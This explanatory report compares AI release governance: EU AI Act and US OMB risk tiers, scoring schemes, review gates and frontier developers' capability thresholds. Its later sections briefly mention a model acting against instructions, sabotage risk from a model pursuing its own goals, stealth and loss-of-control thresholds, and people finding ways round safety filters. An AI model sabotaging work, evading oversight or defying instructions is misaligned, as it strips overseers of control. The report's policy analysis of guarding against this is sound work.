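# Governance frameworks for AI release: risk tiers, approval gates, review boards and sandboxes

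## What an AI release framework decides

An AI release framework is an organisation's rules for deciding which AI systems people may use, what checks those systems must pass first, and who can refuse a release. Release here means making a system available to anyone outside the team that built it, from a few testers to the whole public. The companies that train frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached) write such frameworks for their own products. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that evaluates these models, found published policies at twelve companies. Hospitals, banks and public agencies write frameworks too, often for systems that someone else built.

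Suppose a hospital licenses one large language model to summarise staff meetings, draft replies to patients' messages and adjust medication doses. A bad meeting summary leads to an awkward correction, while a bad dose can kill. Putting all three jobs through the review the hospital would want for doses would be excessive for meeting summaries, and approving all three after a good demonstration would be too lax for doses.

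### The two errors

Reviewing every proposal in full is slow. At Bryan Health System, five specialist groups for clinical matters, IT and security, law, quality and data have each written a twelve-question assessment, so a full review has sixty questions. A workgroup looks at each proposal first and decides whether it needs all five assessments (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, *AI Safety in Health Systems*, 2026). UChicago Medicine also sorts every submission by risk before evaluation begins (Dyrda, *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product*, 2026).

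Without this kind of sorting, the review queue grows. In a 2025 survey of health systems by the firm Elion, most reported four to six new AI submissions a month, and half finalised fewer than three decisions. Elion is a vendor, so its figures deserve some caution, but there is other evidence of high volume. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) reports that one hospital system, CommonSpirit, tracks 260 active AI tools. Besides the delay, reviewers who spend a morning on the meeting summariser have less time for the dosing tool.

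Approving a system after a demonstration is fast, but it lets bad systems through. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six document tasks typical of financial firms, each in three set-ups, for a total of 72 combinations. On one run of one case, roughly what a committee sees at a demonstration, 57 were fully correct. Only 32 met a stricter standard, which required at least 99% accuracy across repeated runs, the same output for the same input, citations that really occur in the source, and stated confidence that helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A firm that relied on the demonstration alone would have approved 25 tools that failed this standard. Ahuja acknowledges that the standard is one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs, and a looser one would shrink the gap.

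A framework can therefore fail by approving a harmful system or by blocking or delaying a good one. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors, and critics of drug regulation have long complained that officials fear the first far more than the second. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, an essay hostile to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues that this is because reporters interview the parents and Congress holds hearings when an approved drug kills a child, while the parents of a child who dies waiting for a drug still under review may never learn that it existed. The essay quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official whose team was ready to recommend approval of recombinant human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign because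 such a fast approval would look bad if anything went wrong. *Drug Evaluations*, an academic paper, also accuses the US system of this bias.

The essay then argues that a mistaken refusal may be the worse error, because mistaken approvals tend to be corrected when victims complain and sue, whereas nothing brings a mistaken refusal to light. This argument applies poorly to hospitals, where a mistaken approval can also stay hidden. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but Joyce and colleagues point out that clinical AI tools are largely invisible to patients, who cannot report a fault in a tool they do not know is being used.

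How strict a release framework should be depends on the stakes. Drug trials conventionally tolerate a 2.5% chance of approving a treatment that does not work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the best threshold for each disease if regulators weighed the harm of each kind of error. It was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in their analysis, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, stricter than the convention. By the same logic, the hospital has to consider both the harm its reply-drafting tool might do and what happens to patients while the tool is under review. If messages now go unanswered for a week, a slow review also harms patients.

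### Where in a system's life a decision can fall

There are at least seven points, including launch, at which someone can stop an AI system, limit it or let it continue.

| Stage | What happens | What someone can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds the model from data | Whether to continue, pause or add protections first |
| Testing | Staff and outside experts measure abilities and look for failures | Whether the results justify any use |
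| Internal deployment | The company that built the model uses it in its own work | Which staff may use it, for which tasks, under what monitoring |
| Limited access | Selected outsiders use it | Who gets in, and what must happen before more do |
| General release | Everyone in the intended group can use it | Whether to approve, approve with limits or refuse |
| Updates | The model, its instructions or its connected tools change | Whether the old approval still holds |
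| Withdrawal | The organisation switches the system off or restores an earlier version | Who can order this, and what takes the system's place |

Early decision points matter because a model can do damage before customers use it. Someone can steal it, or the company's own staff can assign it work it should not do. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

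The late points matter because approval becomes outdated. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, propose a life cycle for AI agents (systems that plan and take actions with little supervision) in which a change to the model, its tools or the surrounding policy triggers a fresh evaluation. They say nobody has yet tested the scheme in practice. Joyce and colleagues likewise want hospitals to consider a new review after a change, and to prepare a substitute workflow in advance so that night staff know how to work without the dosing tool if it goes offline. Monitoring after release seems to be rare in cases where things go wrong. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) studied 480 AI incidents and counted only 24 as internally monitored.

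The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, written for large US banks, says that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but allows a bank to start earlier if it has an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Under this approach, a bank can restrict the use of an unvalidated model instead of refusing it.

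### The developer and the deployer

The developer, which trains and releases the model, usually shares these decisions with the deployer, here the hospital, which puts it to a particular use. The developer can measure what the model can do, including things it should do for nobody, such as helping to make a biological weapon. But it does not know how a given ward records its prescriptions or who checks them at the weekend.

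A developer's decision to release a model does not settle whether a hospital should use it to adjust doses. The hospital knows its wards but may know little about the model. The Federal Reserve warns in its guidance that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but it still considers validating a bought model an important part of the bank's job. It also notes that similar models at two banks can carry different risks. A general-purpose language model leaves more of the work to the deployer, because each user can put it to a new use. Joyce and colleagues say the hospital team that introduces such a tool must define its range of uses and assess safety and performance across that range.

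A hospital that trains the model further on its own records also takes on part of the developer's role. *AI Governance in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson, notes that a March 2026 discussion draft of US legislation would let courts treat a deployer that substantially modifies a system as a developer when deciding liability. The draft is not law, but hospitals that customise their tools have reason to follow it.

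### The devices and where they come from

A risk tier groups AI uses by how much harm they could do and determines which checks apply. The EU AI Act sets such tiers in law. For medicine, *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* proposes three tiers. Low-risk tools go straight into use with a follow-up review, while tools in the two higher tiers need human oversight and approval from a research ethics committee. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic instead sort models by capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory.

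A gate is a point that a system may pass only when its team has shown the required evidence and a named person or rule has approved it. A review board is a standing group that gives that approval or advises on it. In a staged release, access opens in steps, and each step depends on what the organisation learned from the last one. Engineers use "sandbox" to mean a test environment cut off from real networks and data, while regulators use it to mean a scheme in which a public authority lets firms test a product under supervision, sometimes with real customers and relaxed rules.

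Other industries had most of these devices first. Drug trials widen exposure step by step. According to *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research, a drug goes to between 20 and 100 people in Phase 1, up to several hundred in Phase 2 and 300 to 3,000 in Phase 3, with further studies after approval. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third, so only six or seven in a hundred get through all three. The gate comes from product development, where Robert Cooper's Stage-Gate method took hold in the 1980s. Cooper's *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System* describes gates as quality checks at which managers decide whether to fund a project or kill it. These gates protected the firm's capital rather than the public, and they decayed in a way that AI reviewers might recognise. Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, concede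 that in many firms teams came to treat passing the gate as the goal and put their effort into slides. Banks developed independent validation for the statistical models behind their decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 version, scales scrutiny to a model's "materiality", meaning how much depends on its output and what the bank uses it for. It also calls for "effective challenge" by experts with enough independence and standing to force changes. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as novel and rapidly evolving, so the hospital's language model would fall outside it even at a bank.

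### One model, three jobs

The same model does all three jobs, so the hospital classifies the jobs. Meeting summaries might need little more than a short self-assessment. Dosing needs the hospital's strictest checks. Replies to patients fall somewhere in between, and how much checking they need depends largely on whether a nurse reads each draft before it goes out. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* draws a similar distinction. It puts a tool that messages patients between visits, without routine clinician review, in one class, and an agent that triages scans before a radiologist sees them in another, because the agent takes consequential action with limited human oversight.

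At the approval gate for the dosing job, the hospital will find little existing evidence it can use. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of 78 studies, found that 69 relied on benchmarks or simulations and only nine reported real clinical use. So the hospital has to produce its own evidence without exposing many patients to the model. It could first run the model on old records in an isolated test environment, then on one ward where a pharmacist approves every dose. Syed and colleagues outline a similar process for an agent that writes clinical notes, with physicians reviewing every note at first and the hospital sampling notes for accuracy as use continues.

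Such review takes staff time. Ahuja found that people had to check all of the output from a tool that showed no confidence levels, but 49% of the output from one that showed both sources and confidence levels.

Someone then has to judge whether the results are good enough. Joyce and colleagues propose keeping the people who oversee a deployment separate, where possible, from those who run it. Some hospitals have decided part of this in advance. The American Hospital Association reports that CommonSpirit will always keep a clinician between an AI tool and the patient when the tool would diagnose or act, so a proposal for unsupervised dosing would fail before any board reviewed its test results.

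All of this depends on the first step, sorting into tiers, which is harder than it looks. Syed and colleagues use four tiers based on the consequences of failure. They put healthcare in the top tier and human-reviewed drafting in the bottom one. A reply to a patient that a nurse checks before sending fits both tiers. They place their note-writing agent in the top tier even though a physician must approve every note, which suggests that they give the setting more weight than the task.

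## Risk tiers: sorting AI uses by what could go wrong

Legislators mostly settle cases like the nurse-checked reply by listing uses, while organisations that sort their own projects more often score each project and combine the scores.

### The EU's list

The EU AI Act is the best-known list. Older guides to it give the wrong dates, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules and moved some of the boundaries. The Act now works like this:

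| Level | Examples | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; making sexual images of real people without consent | Nobody may sell or use the system for this | 2 February 2025; two newer bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, Annex III | Hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing | Full set of duties | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, Annex I | AI in medical devices, lifts, toys | Full set of duties, alongside product safety law | 2 August 2028 |
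| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people; mark generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Voluntary codes | No date |

Papers differ even on the number of risk levels in the EU AI Act. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners who classify systems under the Act, gives four. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) gives three, because it does not treat the transparency duties as a separate level.

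The Annex I route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product already needs an assessment by an outside body. Software that recommends a drug dose is normally a medical device of this kind, so in the EU the hospital's dosing tool would be high-risk. Under the Omnibus, a system that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

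Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. A provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system or markets it under their own name) can still argue that a listed system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk because it does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. But a system that profiles people, by processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work or their health, is always high-risk. In hiring, a tool that converts CVs to a common format could probably use the exemption, but one that ranks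 the applicants could not, even if a manager makes the decision. The dosing tool could not use it either, because the exemption covers only Annex III.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) divides Articles 9 to 15, which hold the main technical duties for high-risk systems, into 87 requirements. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give deployers usable instructions, make human oversight possible and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. Before launch, it must also complete a conformity assessment, which it may carry out itself for most Annex III systems. Deployers, whose duties are lighter, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the system's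 effect on fundamental rights.

The European Union explains in the Omnibus's recitals that it delayed the rules because technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were late, which made compliance harder than expected. Some systems gain much more than the 16 months allowed by the new Annex III date. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. On that wording, a company could buy a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and run it for years outside the high-risk rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

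The hospital's meeting summaries would fall at the bottom of the list. The replies probably would too, as long as a nurse reads and sends them. If the model answered patients by itself, the transparency duties would apply and patients would have to know they were talking to a machine. The hospital might have a high-risk system if it also let the tool move urgent-looking messages to the top of the queue, because Annex III includes emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover such borderline cases, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

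### The US federal rule

US federal agencies use a simpler scheme with one higher tier, "high-impact". The White House budget office, OMB, set it out in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes fifteen categories of use to be high-impact, including diagnosis and treatment, access to benefits, much of policing, and pre-employment screening. An agency can overturn the presumption by giving its chief AI officer a written explanation.

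For a high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment, with comments from an independent reviewer and the signature of whoever accepts the risk;
- monitor the system in use;
- train its operators;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give people affected a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
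- collect feedback from users and the public.

If the agency cannot comply, it must stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt once the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

The definition is vague. At a veterans' hospital, the dosing tool would fall in a presumed category, and OMB says that human oversight does not by itself keep a use out of the tier. But if a pharmacist approves every dose, a team could argue either that the model's suggestion is a principal basis for the dose or that the pharmacist's judgement is. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, says this "can be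 really hard to tell", and that whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all would be a much easier line to draw.

Agencies have used this discretion. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory, of which agencies labelled 445, or 12.3%, high-impact. The equivalent share was 16.5% a year earlier, under a Biden-era test that also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. Among the uses Brookings could match across both years, 175 kept the stricter label, 32 lost it and eight gained it. The 32 included tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of these downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. According to FedScoop, agencies also decided that 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not.

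The US and EU lists treat hiring differently. OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside that tier. In the EU, a tool that evaluates job applicants is on the Annex III list, and if it profiles them, its provider cannot have it exempted.

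Labeling a use high-impact also does not guarantee that the agency carries out the required risk measures. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about those measures. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or switch the systems off. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses around that date, so the gap has probably narrowed. But the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update. NASA said that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

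### Combining scores

An organisation without a statutory list usually scores its projects, and how it combines the scores can matter more than the scores themselves. Suppose the hospital rates each job from 1 to 5 on the severity of the worst plausible harm, the number of people it reaches, the system's autonomy and how hard the harm would be to undo. A combined score of up to 2 means low risk, above 2 and up to 3.5 medium, and above 3.5 high. The ratings below are invented. They apply when a nurse reads every reply and a pharmacist on one ward approves every dose.

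| Job | Severity | Scale | Autonomy | Irreversibility | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 (low) | 2 (low) |
| Replies to patients | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 (medium) | 4 (high) |
| Dose adjustment | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 (low) | 5 (high) |

Averaging rates the dosing tool, which can kill someone, as safer than drafting letters, because three 1s dilute the 5. One could dispute the 1 for irreversibility, since it assumes that the pharmacist catches every mistake in time, and a fatal dose can't be undone. But even with a 5 there, the average is only 3, or medium. A longer questionnaire can also lower the average. If it had four more questions and the dosing tool scored 1 on each, the tool's original average would fall from 2 to 1.5.

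Taking the highest score puts dosing in the right tier, but it puts the replies there too, so the hospital loses a distinction it needs. A compromise is to use severity to set a use's minimum tier, and autonomy and scale to decide how much testing it needs within that tier.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) applies the highest-score rule to AI agents. An assessor rates the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including what actions it may take, how far harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse its actions and how sensitive its data is. A score of 3 on any dimension, or full autonomy, puts the agent in the top tier. Top-tier agents get controls such as third-party validation and continuous monitoring, and may need approval from the organisation's board.

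Liu and colleagues also calculate an average score, which they say helps separate low risk from medium, but it has no effect in the published rule. An agent is low-risk only if it scores 1 on everything, and an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2, which already makes the agent medium-risk.

They tried the framework on seven illustrative profiles that they scored themselves. Four came out high, three medium and none low. Even an autocomplete tool that only suggests code to a programmer was medium, because it retains information from the session and may read confidential code, though elsewhere in the paper they expect such tools to be in the lowest tier. A decision-support system averaged 1.42 but went to the top tier for handling regulated data, as they intended. Patient records are also regulated data, so at a hospital ARC would put the dosing tool, the reply tool and perhaps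 even the meeting summariser (if staff discuss patients) in the top tier. The hospital would again be reviewing everything in full.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that this is too strict, noting that Britain's National Health Service adopted AI tools that transcribe consultations despite their high-risk features. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build protections. That is a good reason to flag the risky property, but a weaker reason to give every flagged system the same controls.

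### How consistently people classify

ARC's own examples suggest that an agent's risk rating can depend heavily on one assessor's judgement. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases and payments, and on their rubric, full authority to execute transactions scores 3. But they gave their transaction agent a 1, the score for a read-only or advisory tool, and it was rated medium when a 3 would have made it high. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that different users may get different results, but they report no trial in which several people scored the same agent.

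There is little direct evidence on how consistently people sort AI uses into risk tiers. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, four raters independently sorted the 87 requirements of the AI Act into three categories. Their agreement was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call that substantial, but agreement between individual pairs of raters went as low as 0.46 in some categories. The raters also shared a professional background, and they were sorting legal requirements rather than AI systems. A product manager and a lawyer classifying the same chatbot might well agree less.

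Software can help with the easier cases. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested an AI system that looks up the Act's text before assigning a scenario to a risk level. About 18% of its high-risk labels were wrong (precision 0.82), and it missed about 12% of the high-risk scenarios (recall 0.88). The scenarios already specified the role, domain, input data and intended use. In a real organisation, someone has to write that description, and much of the disagreement about risk levels is over what it should say.

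The federal inventories allow a rough comparison of how agencies classify their AI uses. Veterans Affairs labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses, and FedScoop describes its high-impact share as very small. Some of this gap must reflect real differences in risk, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and the health department mostly funds, regulates and researches. But an earlier FedScoop review of agencies' plans found that their processes for deciding what counted as high-impact varied in complexity, so the two shares are hard to compare.

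### General-purpose models and drift

Classifying an AI tool by use requires knowing how it will be used, but staff decide how to use a general-purpose chatbot each time they type a prompt. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more. The Department of Energy first labelled two of Microsoft's Copilot products at a national laboratory high-impact, then relabelled them not high-impact around the April deadline. Both labels are guesses unless there is a record of what people at the laboratory do with Copilot.

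The EU holds whoever changes an AI system's purpose responsible. If a hospital turns a general chatbot into a dosing tool, the hospital becomes the provider and takes on the duties that come with that role. Under the Omnibus, the original company must then help by handing over documentation, describing known failure modes and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Vendors therefore have a reason to put that restriction in every contract. A hospital that went ahead anyway would have to show that the tool was safe without the vendor's help.

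EU lawmakers partly stopped classifying image generators by use. The new bans cover systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent. They also cover systems intended for other uses if those systems can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical modification and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it.

Drift is harder to catch because often nobody decides on it. Suppose a nurse pastes a patient's blood results into the reply tool, asks whether to change the dose, and gets a sensible answer. A month later half the ward is doing it. The reply tool, which the hospital approved for writing letters, has become its second dosing tool. OMB treats a significant change in context, scope or purpose as a modification that calls for reassessment, and Liu and colleagues tell users to rescore an agent when its abilities, tools or setting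 change. Both depend on somebody noticing and reporting the change, but the nurse has no reason to think there is anything to report. The hospital would do better to read a sample of the tool's logs every month to see what people are asking it. It could also block dosing questions in the reply tool.

### Small harms and convenient descriptions

A tier based on the worst single outcome can miss harm that builds up. Suppose a hospital sends 2,000 replies a week, and one in 200 contains a mildly wrong instruction that the nurse misses. That affects ten patients a week, or 520 a year, each with a problem too small to look serious on a risk form. ARC has dimensions for the spread of harm and for harm through accumulation, but it scores one system at a time. A hospital system with hundreds of AI tools could put every one in the lowest tier and never add up the errors. Estimating the total harm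 expected in a year, for each tool and then for all of them, would address this better than adding another column to the form, though the error rates would be rough until the tools had been used for a while.

The people who describe a project usually want to launch it, and the wording of most schemes leaves them room to make it sound lower-risk. Under a "principal basis" test, a team can write that the AI merely informs a decision, and under Article 6(3) it can call the work preparatory. The incentive is especially clear in the US, where a waiver exempts a use from one or more of the seven required practices and must be renewed every year, while a finding that the use is not high-impact exempts it from all seven. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in the inventories, compared with 110 uses that fell into categories presumed to be high-impact but that agencies had determined were not.

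None of this proves that agencies are gaming the rule. The Environmental Protection Agency may well have been right to relabel a records management system as not high-impact. But outsiders can't tell an honest correction from a convenient one unless the agency publishes its reasons. OMB requires a public summary of each such decision, and it lets chief AI officers overrule their staff.

The European Commission proposed dropping a similar check, the requirement that providers who use the Article 6(3) exemption register their systems in a public database. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, records objections from civil society groups, the EU's data protection authorities and an official advisory committee, which argued that companies should not keep such classifications to themselves. The final law keeps the registration requirement but shortens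 the form. Providers must also document their assessment before launch, and national authorities can ask to see it.

### How long the list should be

Industry groups and many legislators favour a short high-risk list because each extra entry adds expense and delay, often for a harmless system. The Commission estimated that postponing the high-risk rules alone would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, and its staff conceded that several of the Act's compliance costs could be higher than first thought. Telecoms companies wanted a longer postponement. The European Union narrowed its definition of "safety component" because the old one risked classifying systems as high-risk when their dangers didn't justify it. A long list also leaves reviewers less time for each system, and agencies that left gaps in the paperwork for most of their deployed high-impact uses might do worse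 with twice as many.

Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. This suggests that something other than the length of the list delayed them.

The main argument for a long list is that its mistakes are more likely to be noticed. A team whose harmless tool is placed in the top tier will complain, and someone can move it down. But if a harmful tool is left off the list, nobody has to test it or write down why it is safe, and the people it affects may not know it exists. A long list with a documented way off it, such as Annex III with Article 6(3), leaves a record in both cases. That makes the longer list the better choice, provided an authority sometimes asks to see the assessments and the exempt systems really are low-risk. The hospital could do the same on a small scale by putting every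 tool that touches patient care in the upper tier and requiring the reply tool's team to argue in writing for a lower one.

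## Capability thresholds: sorting models by what they can do

Frontier developers classify a model by the most dangerous things it could do or help someone do, as well as by its uses. A hospital can sort its AI tools by use because it knows what each is for. The company that trained the model underlying those tools learns a user's purpose only from what the user types, if at all, and someone who wants to make a biological weapon can use the same model. Banning a use stops the people who obey the ban and some of those who get caught. It doesn't work once someone has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because the thief can run the model privately and train away its refusals.

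### From a threat to a safeguard

A capability threshold starts from a scenario in which many people are harmed. One scenario in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that terrorists without specialist training make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI sets the threshold at the ability a model would need to make this significantly more likely. A model reaches this threshold if it can give someone with a basic technical background enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a known threat. The fixed date matters because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small improvements could together enable someone to make a weapon without any single improvement looking significant.

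Next, OpenAI runs automated tests covering five stages of making a biological weapon, from conceiving it to releasing it. The company decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. Slower checks can follow, such as laboratory studies or trials by human experts. If the model is over the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development and against misuse before release. Finally, the company estimates the risk that remains with those protections in place (the residual risk) and decides whether to accept it.

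Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and sets each threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. It treats the risk from a model below every threshold as acceptable. A badly placed threshold or a weak test could therefore allow a dangerous model to be released before anyone had checked whether its safeguards were good enough.

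### What each company counts as dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. High models need safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them. This is because an insider could misuse a Critical model, or the model itself could act against instructions. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model.

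OpenAI applies these thresholds to only three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new since 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, sets a much lower threshold for harm. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its definition of systemic risk includes a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 60 people would exceed that death toll but fall far short of "severe" under the first framework. The newer document has three tiers each for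 cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. For the first two areas, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the first framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The death toll therefore seems to have had little influence on where OpenAI put the capability thresholds.

Anthropic's system began in 2023 with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which at first classified both models and safeguards. From 2024, an ASL meant a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic ended that unconditional promise in Version 3, published in February 2026, for reasons related to competitors.

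Version 3 kept the thresholds and the ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters that screen conversations, payments to people who find ways round the filters, and security against theft. But Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future levels, which it had found too rigid. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, recommends that any developer in the industry whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that the model will not cause a catastrophe. Alongside this recommendation, it lists Anthropic's own plans, some of which are more modest. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, welcomes the added transparency but notes that these reports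 still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself.

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels for some risks that are significant but not yet severe. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, it also raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. This standard covers insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google DeepMind does not require protections against misuse until it deploys the model externally, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold applies before then.

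The thresholds differ most outside biology:

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make new ones, or completes the work unaided | Helps people with basic training make known weapons; substitutes for scarce experts in making new ones | One tracked and one critical level, both for help to groups with low to medium resources |
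| Cyberattack | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: does so against hardened targets, using new flaws or new strategies | No separate threshold | One critical level, for help that adds harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated AI research | High: equals a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: full automation, or progress at five times the 2024 speed | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | One level for substantial acceleration, one for full automation |
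| Loss of control | Exploratory tiers, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* only | Heavily used systems with wide access and some capacity for sabotage | One tracked level, for stealth and awareness of surroundings |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | One exploratory critical level |

A model could therefore be rated Critical by OpenAI for its hacking ability alone and cross none of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could still restrict the model or, under its policy, pause for any reason, but the thresholds would not require it to do either.

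### When nobody can rule it out

OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold but cannot show that it is above it. Suppose every model above a threshold passes a certain test, and so do half the models below it. A model that fails must be below the threshold, if the test was run properly. But if one model in ten is above the threshold, a pass raises the probability that a given model is above it only from 10% to about 18%.

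When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to choose a default. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In an ordinary product test, by contrast, the product passes unless the tester finds a fault. OpenAI's approach makes sense when a missed danger could kill thousands, but false alarms also do harm because safeguards block legitimate work too.

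Anthropic has handled the same doubt differently. In February 2026, it determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to argue that it had addressed the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The report gave outsiders much of the analysis they would have wanted if the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic still relied on its own judgement to classify the model.

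The "cannot rule out" rule works less well as models improve. Once every new model passes the easy tests, they all count as over the threshold, and the developer needs harder evidence to tell them apart.

### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

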